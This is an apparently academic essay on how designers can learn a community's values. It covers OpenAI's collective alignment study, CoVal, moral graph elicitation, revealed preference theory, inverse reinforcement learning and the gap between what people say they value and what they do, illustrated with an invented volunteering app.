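For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge examples instead of writing principles. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four possible responses, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good response. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

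Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's tastes, so the 80% is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it seems.

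Researchers and software turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because this could enable large-scale manipulation. It postponed a proposal to allow erotica for adults until it had better safeguards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes both proposals as rejected, but OpenAI had already said it intended to allow the erotica.

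OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up, examined participants' reasons more closely. It published about 15,000 criteria for responses to 986 prompts from the same study. Participants had rated supplied criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

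A shorter version of the dataset keeps, for each prompt, up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For the Senegal question, it leaves out both criteria about religion. It is easier to use, but a designer who saw only this version wouldn't know that participants disagreed about religion.

In the full version, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. One person's 10 counts as much as an average of 5 from sixteen people, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. The weighting keeps unusual concerns visible, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes a criterion and rates it highly.

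Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the group's combined ranking of a pair of responses about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences better than an individual's.

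### Moral graphs

Both companies' methods favour widely supported views. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose moral graph elicitation, which can prioritise a value that few people hold at first. They tested it on 500 Americans with three divisive questions, including one about abortion advice.

A language model first interviews each participant about how an AI should respond in a particular case. A participant might say the AI should tell a frightened girl to talk to her parents. The model asks why this matters and what the participant would pay attention to when giving such advice. It then writes a card describing the value behind the answer, which might be finding people who will stay with the girl whatever she decides.

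Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another in the same situation, and judge whether each person became wiser. If enough participants think so, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. The top-ranked values are those that people tend to see as wiser than the alternatives. Klingefjord and colleagues found that these often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although those people had no extra votes.

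About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair. These figures are encouraging, but they come from people who had just spent time on the exercise. It's also hard to tell whether a value is wiser or only has a better story, especially when a language model writes the stories. The graph only provides a target for training, and the 2024 paper leaves the training to future work.

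OpenAI helped fund this work through a grant programme for democratic input. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in its own collective alignment work.

### Two small studies from 2026

Smaller projects can focus on one tool in one place. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. Seven of them also joined a 90-minute online town hall. The app existed only as sketches, so residents could still influence what data it would use.

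Privacy and data security was the most common concern, chosen by 18 of the 28 people who answered that question (64.3%). One resident worried that the app might sell information to insurers, and another hoped it would help stop an insurer from refusing to renew a policy. The researchers turned the results into a map of nine "value dimensions", each linked to design requirements. Here are three of them, with shortened requirements.

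| Value dimension | What residents reported | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy boundaries | Concern about how the app would use their photographs | Explain this before upload, and let residents delete photographs |
| Fairness across neighbourhoods | Vacant lots and neighbours' plants affect risk too | Explain which shared conditions count towards the score |
| Resident decision authority | Cost and property rules limit what they can change | Adapt advice to owners, renters and people in shared buildings |

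The map makes it easy to check whether a requirement follows from the evidence. But some of its dimensions aren't values in the sense of guiding ideas about what is desirable. "Workflow guidance and input quality" is about taking usable photographs, and "ongoing use and return value" is about what would bring residents back to the app. A designer could keep these as requirements without listing them as values.

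In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), twelve researchers kept diaries of occasions when a language model's help with their research didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, they discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which values were at stake. One participant had asked a model how to protect distressed people in a study. It suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would make the study less faithful to lived experience.

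Participants named values specific to research, such as scientific integrity, replicability and intellectual humility, and personal values, such as sustainability, human care and respect. A list based only on the norms of research might have left out the personal values. Some participants also wanted the option of not using the model at all, which researchers could easily overlook if they studied only how to improve its responses.

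The diaries helped because people rarely described their experiences in terms of values at first. Even so, participants often struggled to connect a bad response to a value, and then to connect that value to a feature that would protect it.

### Objections to participation

Seven people at a town hall can't represent a county of nearly ten million, and volunteers may differ from other residents. But finding a value takes far fewer people than measuring how common it is. If one resident in ten would raise a particular value, a random group of 7 has a 48% chance of including no one who would. The chance falls to 28% for a group of 12 and 4% for a group of 30.

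This reply assumes that everyone has a chance of being included. None of the 30 Los Angeles residents lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, two of the communities the 2025 fires hit hardest, and recruiting another hundred people in the same way might not have helped much. In the constitution experiment, researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, although such people may have distinctive worries about it. For a small workshop, it's better to seek out people in different situations than to try to mirror the whole population.

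Facilitators also influence what people say and which statements are kept. Arzberger and colleagues gave participants no list of values, but encouraged them to avoid broad terms such as fairness and autonomy. Neither term appears among the values the researchers describe. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution couldn't give a chatbot that ability. Removing it was reasonable for training, but the statement was still evidence that a participant cared about law and order.

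Using no facilitator wouldn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the questions. A better remedy is to keep the original answers alongside the edited ones, as OpenAI and Huang et al. did by publishing their data. Two facilitators can also run separate sessions with similar groups and compare the results. If a value comes up in only one facilitator's sessions, the designer can ask the other group about it directly.

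Taking part can change people's values as well as reveal them. Participants in the Dutch lockdown consultation said it made them more aware of the government's dilemmas, and moral graph elicitation asks people whether one value is wiser than another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a community values now, but less so for a designer who wants to know what members would endorse after thinking about it, since a first reaction may rest on a misunderstanding.

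Most of the community hasn't been through the same discussion as the workshop participants. Participants might give up a strict rule about returning favours while other uHelp members still expect people to follow it. Collecting participants' private answers before and after a workshop would show how much their views changed. If they changed a lot, the designer should explain the participants' reasons to the other members and ask for their views before changing the app.

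Finally, an organisation can consult people and then do what it had already planned. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that attempts to make AI alignment more democratic don't seem to have been meaningfully adopted. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control also depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. By that standard, neither company gave the public much control, because both kept the final decision.

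The disability principle and the revised rule on political content show that consultation can lead to changes. An organisation can also be right to refuse a proposal. OpenAI's participants, for example, ranked the responses to each prompt separately and didn't have to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. But before a consultation starts, an organisation can say which decisions are open and promise to give reasons for anything it refuses. uHelp's developers could go further and agree to let members decide a few rules, such as whether to show a public record of help.

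## What behaviour can and cannot show about values

uHelp's developers can learn something about members without inviting anyone to a workshop. The app already records who asks for help, who offers it and which requests each volunteer picks. These records include members who never answer questionnaires, and they show what people did, not what they would like to have done. The hard part is getting from there to what people care about.

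### What consistent choices reveal

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed that they start from people's choices. Until then they had explained purchases by the "utility" people get from them, which nobody knew how to measure. According to *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), the main principle of his revealed preference theory is that a person who takes one option when she could have had another reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson added a test of consistency, the weak axiom, under which a person who has revealed that she prefers *x* to *y* should never reveal the opposite preference.

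Suppose Noor volunteers for five hours in a week when visits and errands each take an hour. She makes one visit and runs four errands, though two visits and two errands would have taken four hours. The next week, a bus strike makes each visit take three hours. If she then spends eight hours on two visits and two errands, when one visit and four errands would have taken seven, her choices violate the axiom.

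Later economists extended the test to longer chains of choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of the test exactly when some utility function fits the list. That means an observer can score every option so that the person never passes up a higher-scoring one she could afford. Economists use such scores to predict choices in situations they haven't observed.

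But a ranking of options doesn't identify the values behind it, because it leaves out the reasons, as with the volunteer who always picks dog-walking requests. A developer would need those reasons to know whether Noor would enjoy phoning lonely members, which uHelp doesn't yet offer.

People can also fail the test because they are acting on a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Erna, a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the bowl holds only one apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices are inconsistent by Samuelson's standard, although she is being polite both times.

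An economist can fix this by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with fruit to spare" as different options. But this method can remove any inconsistency, because no two occasions are exactly alike. For example, the man Noor visits may have fallen ill in the second week. The observer has to know which differences matter to Erna or Noor, which is a large part of what the observer was trying to find out.

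Choices also depend on beliefs. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) borrows the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded from this that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi would make poor predictions about what she will choose to eat.

Some economists and philosophers avoid the problem by defining a preference as just a pattern in choices. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that economists can then predict behaviour without taking sides in psychological disputes. Beck replies that they could do this equally well by treating preferences as mental states defined by their causes and effects. He also presses the standard objection that if preferring falafel just *is* choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. Hausman (2000) argues for abandoning the notion of revealed preference in *Revealed preference,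 belief, and game theory*.

A designer can use patterns in volunteers' behaviour to forecast how many will take Sunday requests, but can't identify their values from those patterns alone, because values are among people's reasons for choosing.

Records of a whole group's behaviour are even harder to interpret. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that economists long treated each household as if one person made its choices, and that household spending often failed tests based on that assumption. Newer models assume that household members have separate preferences and bargain with each other. A community's records could look just as inconsistent even if each member's choices were perfectly consistent.

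### A member who never asks for help

Since joining uHelp two years ago, Irene has visited older neighbours dozens of times and has never asked for anything. Here are some explanations that fit her record equally well, and what each would mean for the app.

| Kind | Explanation | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Value | She prizes managing on her own | Leave her alone |
| Value | She thinks others need the help more | Show her when volunteers have time to spare |
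| Value | She wants to keep her affairs private | Let members send a request to one person |
| Belief | She thinks nobody would come | Show how often requests succeed |
| Belief | She thinks only people over 70 may ask | Explain who can use the app |
| Constraint | Her hands are too stiff to type a request | Add spoken requests |
| Constraint | Her daughter already does everything she needs | Nothing |

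Two more years of the same behaviour wouldn't distinguish between these. The corrected formula for balanced give and take would also give Irene the top score under all seven, even if she badly needs help and can't type.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists have tried to automate inferring motives from actions. In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, a number that programmers assign to its actions or their results. In inverse reinforcement learning, software observes someone's actions and searches for a reward that would make those actions sensible. If a volunteer keeps crossing town to visit the same man, passing over several nearer requests, the software might infer that she values visiting him more than she minds the travel.

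Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) review this work in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Early methods looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. People make mistakes, however, so many later methods assume that they choose better options more often but not always:

P(*a*) = exp(*β* *R*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β* *R*(*b*))

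Here *R*(*a*) is the reward for action *a*, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. The rationality parameter *β* sets how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and when *β* is large she almost always takes the best option.

With only two options, the formula can be turned round to give

*β* × (difference in reward) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose a volunteer chooses visits over errands 73% of the time. The right-hand side is then ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, which determines the product but neither of its factors. She may slightly prefer visits and choose fairly carefully (*β* = 1, difference 1), or her preference may be ten times as strong but she chooses carelessly (*β* = 0.1, difference 10), perhaps because she answers requests while cooking dinner.

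The two explanations predict different choices when conditions change. If a clearer screen raised the careless volunteer's *β* to 1, she would choose visits more than 99.99% of the time, while the other volunteer would still choose them 73% of the time.

If *β* is the same for all of one person's choices, not knowing it does little harm to her own ranking, because multiplying all her rewards by ten leaves their order unchanged. But not knowing *β* matters when a designer combines members' weights. Software that assumed *β* = 1 for everyone would record these two volunteers as caring equally about visits, and any group mean calculated from those weights would be wrong.

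The formula also treats mistakes as random. If uHelp always lists errands first and tired volunteers tap whatever is at the top, the software will infer that they value errands. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Owain Evans and colleagues in which repeated mistakes of this kind led to incorrect inferences. They also point out that a system can cause the behaviour it learns from, as when manipulative advertising gets people to buy a product and the software then infers that they like it.

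### Why simple explanations don't settle it

One might hope that enough data would eventually separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it wouldn't. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and errors. Together these produce a policy *π*, the person's action in every possible situation:

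*p*(*R*) = *π*

They then assume that the observer already knows *π* perfectly, so there is nothing more to learn by watching.

Even then, every possible reward fits the observed behaviour, because for any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. A system that tries to help a person could therefore serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this as regret, the gap between what the system achieves for her and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the system does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible.

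Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to Irene, they look like this:

| What Irene wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
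| Exactly what she does, at every moment | She always gets it right |
| To avoid everything she does | She always picks the worst option |

These explanations are short because they add only a line or two to the information needed to reproduce all of Irene's behaviour, which any explanation that fits must contain. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were, and that takes a lot of information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of those people's choices has to include such details.

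This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every explanation has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses all the rewards and has a planner that seeks the lowest reward. In the volunteer's case, *β* = −1 and a difference of −1 also multiply to 1, so she might dislike visits and usually choose wrongly.

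A poker example makes the reversal more plausible. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger, and she stays in. She may want to win and think she will because the odds favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. Staying in is sensible in both cases, even though the two goals are exact opposites.

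The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs, which seems a small limitation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

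People nevertheless judge one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. A designer who infers values from behaviour also relies on them, so it makes sense to write them down where members of the community can dispute them.

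### Adding assumptions, questions and new situations

Assumptions about human psychology can narrow the possibilities. Evans and colleagues allowed for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and estimated them together with people's preferences.

Suppose a volunteer signs up every Monday for a Saturday visit and cancels every Saturday morning. An observer who attributes the cancellations to bias may conclude that she values the visits but finds it hard to get out of bed. But she may instead value her sleep and sign up because she can't say no. Her record of sign-ups and cancellations doesn't show which choice is the mistake.

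Assuming that people are roughly rational helps too, because it makes the third explanation of Irene's behaviour very unlikely. However, it favours the second, in which she never makes a mistake. The observer also has to assume something about the rewards, for instance that people want fairly few things and keep wanting them from day to day.

Researchers can also combine actions with other kinds of evidence. Liscio and colleagues accept that we can't estimate both people's rationality and their values from actions alone, which helps explain why they count people's justifications as evidence. They cite a method by Siebert and colleagues that estimates value systems from survey choices and the reasons people give for them, giving priority to the reasons. Questions about a particular action work best, since people often find it easier to talk about values in a concrete situation.

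Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to asking people too, because answering a question is also behaviour. If Irene says she likes managing on her own, she may mean it, or she may be too embarrassed to mention her hands. To use her answer, the developers have to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That is a weaker assumption than they would need to guess her motives without asking her, but it doesn't settle what to do when her words and actions conflict.

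Observing people in varied situations is the third source of help. If people always chose perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would reveal their rewards, except for the scale. But people don't always choose perfectly, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would learn nothing from new situations, because it already knows what the person would do in all of them. Once an observer has made some assumptions, though, a new situation can rule out explanations that the old ones couldn't.

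uHelp could, for example, let members send a request to one named neighbour. If Irene then starts asking for help, privacy becomes a much better explanation than independence. If she doesn't, privacy becomes less likely, provided that she noticed the new option.

Developers could check for carelessness in a similar way, by offering a volunteer two identical visits, one of which involves an extra half-hour on the bus. Someone who picks the longer journey almost as often as the shorter one is probably not paying much attention. (Or she likes buses. Even this test needs an assumption about what people want.)

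### Inferring motives from computer use

Language models have made it practical to look for motives in much messier records. General User Models, a system that Omar Shaikh and colleagues described in 2025, draws conclusions about people's behaviour and preferences from their computer use. Other researchers have used audio recordings, phones and wearable devices.

In April 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, went further and tried to infer why people do what they do. Their software works in stages:

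1. It takes screenshots as someone types and clicks, and a language model transcribes and summarises them.
2. A model turns these into observations, for example that a user asked a chatbot to make her paper more theoretical and then rejected the result as too pretentious.
3. A model looks for observations from the same day that conflict or form a pattern, and suggests a motive behind them.
4. It repeats this with the motives from different days, to see which recur and which belong to one setting.

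The same behaviour can be consistent with different motives. Someone who juggles administrative tasks and also volunteers for extra lab duties may tend to take on too much. Someone who juggles the same tasks while more important work sits unfinished may be procrastinating. Earlier systems mostly grouped behaviour that looked similar or happened recently, so they could miss such connections.

Nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days and rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Half of the statements came from the new method and half from General User Models. The new method's statements scored much higher for revealing something important about who the person was (1.17 against −0.37), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72).

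The study is too small to support Zhao and colleagues' claim of greater depth without a loss of accuracy. They base the claim on a difference in accuracy that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but with 174 ratings from nine people, the study could easily have missed a real loss. The reported figures are compatible with a drop of nearly 0.9 points.

It's also unclear how well people can judge such statements. Several participants said they had learned things about themselves from the software. But if people were unaware of a motive before the software suggested it, their agreement is weak evidence that they have it. People also tend to accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone, and the statement that someone "pursues multiple commitments without a single clear focus" would fit many students. A stricter test would be to mix in statements about other participants and see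 whether people could pick out their own.

The instructions to the model probably also influenced what it found. They said that insights often grow from contradictions and told it to look for tensions. Many of the resulting statements were about inner conflict, such as wanting to study a subject deeply but relying on AI when short of time.

A second study tested whether the inferred motives were useful. Zhao and colleagues built an assistant called Dawn, which suggests ways to help with a person's current tasks. Twelve new participants rated 140 suggestions, half of which drew on inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the suggestions that drew on motives scored 4.60 for addressing participants' underlying needs, and the others scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

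This is better evidence than agreement with a description, because the inferred motives had to improve the advice. Some of the advice may still have been good for anyone. Dawn proposed small tasks with scheduled breaks to a student writing a report, which would also help many people whose motives it had never inferred.

When designers list a community's values, motives like these are most useful as questions to put to members. The software connected one participant's habit of checking Instagram likes, coding rankings and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he judges himself by external measures. He found this convincing, but he may not think status *should* matter, and may wish he cared less about it. A designer who added status to his values without asking him would be assuming that he endorses what he habitually does.

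Some of the errors came from the short period of observation. One participant's recording fell in her spring break, and she said the statements described who she was that week. Others came from the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Another participant, a researcher, spent time cooking with friends, and the software inferred that this was bad for his work. At first he wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much, but he came to agree only that cooking and work competed for his time, not that this was a problem. He could correct the mistake because the study's researchers showed him the statement, whereas an assistant that acted on it without telling him might have scheduled work in his free evenings.

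## When stated values and conduct disagree

Joost, an invented uHelp volunteer, says at every meeting that all members deserve help equally. In two years he has picked only requests from people who go to his church. Developers who rely on what he says will give equality a high weight in his profile, while developers who rely on his record will give it almost none and may add loyalty, which he has never mentioned.

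### How closely people follow their values

One way to study whether people act on their stated values is to choose acts that should express a particular value and ask people how often they do them. For example, people who value stimulation should be more likely to do risky things for the thrill. The three studies in *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that some values are linked to behaviour more strongly than others.

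| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide some of the links between values and behaviour. Most people keep promises to their friends because breaking them would cause trouble, so those who care little about benevolence act much like those who care a lot. A weak link can therefore come from people behaving better than their values, rather than from hypocrisy. This is still a problem for uHelp's developers, because benevolence is probably the value they most want to infer from the records.

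Looking at one value at a time can also make people seem more inconsistent than they are. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2017), 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States reported their values and rated their own and a partner's behaviour. Values on one side of Schwartz's circle promoted an act, while those on the opposite side inhibited it. Someone who rates universalism highly may therefore rarely act on it if she rates achievement even higher. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of helpful and harmful behaviour, likewise recommends studying the whole structure of values behind an act.

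Studies usually find that values and behaviour are weakly to moderately related. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, showed that the relation is stronger among people who consider the value important, even for tightly constrained behaviour such as spending on clothes and shoes. A very high rating for privacy is therefore a better predictor of what a member will do than a middling one, which predicts little. But participants in this study reported their own behaviour, and someone who likes to seem adventurous can exaggerate both the value and the behaviour.

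Experiments give a better idea of how far intentions carry over into behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. Intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by only 0.36. These participants had already formed an intention to act, which people often don't do for the values they hold.

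### Payments and clicks

Economists call a similar gap hypothetical bias. People say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared hypothetical and real payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, equivalent to saying €13.50 and paying €10. Averages are higher because a few studies found very large gaps. An earlier review by List and Gallet (2001) estimated that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.

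List and Gallet found that people exaggerate the value of public goods more than that of private ones, which can distort the order of their priorities. A survey of this kind in Súdwest-Fryslân could overrate the landscape, which everybody shares, relative to lower household bills. Real payments are also an imperfect measure of value, since a resident who loves the landscape may pay nothing and hope that her neighbours will.

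On social media, the relevant conduct is mostly clicking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based ranking and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the ranked political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but might also show people more posts from their own side.

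*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much such content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they hadn't engaged with them any more than with low-quality ones.

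Kim and colleagues counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a kind of low-quality news and gave it no more than one coin. By that definition, 34 of the 38 eligible people showed a gap, but the definition is generous. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a person could count as wanting to avoid something after giving it almost an average share.

Twenty-one of the 34 participants completed an interview, and the researchers excluded one because of problems with the data. Each chose an imaginary user, described the values that should guide that person's feed, and arranged posts from a set of 15. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and resembled a feed ranked by engagement even less than random feeds did. But the engagement ranking used the posts' original totals on Facebook, so the comparison is between what 20 young people would recommend to somebody else and what Facebook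 users once clicked on. It can't measure how far any of the 20 depart from their own values.

Their feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked one. Kim and colleagues offer this as some reassurance about echo chambers, but it is limited because they had deliberately put a range of political views into the 15 posts.

### Why a gap appears

Joost's words and record could disagree for at least seven reasons, and the developers would need different evidence to detect each.

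| Cause | How it would explain Joost | What would help reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | He praises equality because the others expect it | A different answer on an anonymous form |
| Lack of self-knowledge | He has never noticed whom he picks | His reaction to seeing his own record |
| Weakness of will | He means to help strangers, then takes the easy request | Regret, or willingness to bind himself in advance |
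| Lack of means | The other members live too far away | What he does when someone offers him a lift |
| Mistaken belief | He thinks nobody else helps people from his church | What he does after seeing who goes without help |
| Change of setting | He applies equality when hiring staff but thinks of uHelp as friendship | His conduct at work |
| Faulty measurement | The app only shows him requests from his contacts | A check of what was on his screen |

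Insincerity and lack of self-knowledge are the hardest to tell apart. An anonymous form removes some of the pressure to look good to others, but Joost may also want to look good to himself. If he seems surprised by his record, that is some evidence that he didn't know, though people can fake surprise.

Weakness of will is easier to detect, because people who recognise it in themselves sometimes take precautions. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a study that offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up, but smokers offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. Staking savings on not smoking is stronger evidence that someone wants to quit than saying so. Refusing the account is weaker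 evidence that a smoker doesn't want to quit, since she may have no savings to stake.

Beliefs can lead people to act against their stated values in two ways. A person can have the facts wrong. Two of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to make trustworthy, educational feeds but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, so they ended up with much the same posts as the engagement ranking. A person can also fail to connect an act with a value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value guides an act only if the person sees the act as an instance of that value. Joost may think of equality as a matter of laws and wages. Asking him what would count as treating uHelp's members equally would show whether he sees picking requests as a matter of equality.

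A change of setting can produce a gap between a person's stated values and their conduct through no fault of their own. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments, values affect behaviour only when something activates them. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish a value's general importance to someone from its importance at a given moment. They asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had just been doing and how much each of nine values had mattered to them at the time. A designer could ask Joost the same questions just after he picks a request.

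Skimina and colleagues also describe a measurement problem that would remain even if everyone answered honestly. Different people can do the same thing for opposite reasons. If half the members at a street party came because they respect tradition and half because they wanted excitement, attendance might not correlate with either value, even though everyone there was acting on one of them.

### Wanting something and valuing it

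A designer who knows why people's conduct differs from their stated values still has to decide what to record. Philosophers have approached this problem through cases like Daniel, who smokes a packet a day but wants to quit.

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Suppose Daniel wants a cigarette but also wants that craving to stop controlling what he does. Frankfurt took the second desire to show where Daniel himself stands. Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it's unclear why it should represent Daniel any better than the craving does. Watson instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it, which means judging it worth having or doing. A squash player who has just lost may want to smash his racket into his opponent's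 face without seeing anything good in doing so. Similarly, a person can act on a craving without changing their judgement of what is worth doing.

One could still hold that conduct settles what people value:

1. Values guide choices, or they wouldn't be values.
2. If a value guides someone's choices, it will show in what they do when they can act on it at some cost.
3. Praising a value costs almost nothing.
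4. So when words and conduct conflict, conduct shows what the person values.

This argument handles Joost's case well, provided that he could see strangers' requests and act on them. But it implies that Daniel values smoking more than his health. Watson would reject the second premise, because people's conduct shows what moved them, and that may be something they see no worth in. Daniel's conduct may also be inconsistent, for instance if he has put money into an account that he loses by smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any set of values can fit a person's behaviour, given suitable assumptions about which acts were mistakes. Anyone who infers values from conduct has therefore already made such assumptions.

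The case for sincere statements starts from Watson's account of valuing:

1. To value something is to judge it worth having or doing.
2. People usually know their own judgements better than observers do.
3. A sincere statement reports such a judgement.
4. So when a sincere statement conflicts with conduct, the statement shows what the person values, and the conduct shows a failure to live up to it.

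The result for Daniel is what most people would expect. Joost's case is the problem, because if he is sincere, he counts as valuing equality however many strangers he passes over. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) takes up an objection from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when it is relevant to a decision. If equality never crosses Joost's mind while he scrolls through requests, he is probably wrong that he values it. If it does, and he feels torn before choosing his friend again, he has a better claim to valuing it.

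A third view gives authority to neither:

1. Statements can rest on ignorance or self-flattery, and conduct on craving, habit or a lack of options.
2. A value that would disappear once the person knew the facts and thought calmly has a weaker claim to guide a system acting for them than one that would survive.
3. So what counts is what the person would endorse under those conditions.

Daniel would probably endorse quitting. If he thought it over and decided the pleasure was worth the risk, then on this view we would respect that decision too. This view leaves Joost's case open, which seems right. If he saw his record, he might start visiting strangers, or he might say that equality is the council's job and that he joined uHelp to look after his friends.

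Nobody can observe what someone would endorse after thinking it over, and a designer who guesses is likely to attribute her own values to that person. Thinking something over can also create a value that wasn't there before. Watson later acknowledged, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people can wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best, simply because those things are fun or thrilling. Calm judgement may therefore leave out part of what a person cares about.

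The values a person endorses on reflection still seem the best standard for a system that acts on their behalf, and both statements and conduct are evidence of those values. Daniel could reasonably complain if an assistant reordered his cigarettes because he always buys them. Conduct is the better guide for forecasts, such as how many volunteers will take Sunday requests. The dispute matters more for weighting the values than for listing them. Equality and loyalty both belong on a list of candidates, and the developers can ask about each.

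### Questioning people whose choices and reasons conflict

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues propose a way to decide whom to ask, and they tested it on the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and could write a reason for each policy they supported. Of 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one reason, and annotators labelled the values in all 3,229 reasons. The researchers kept the five most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

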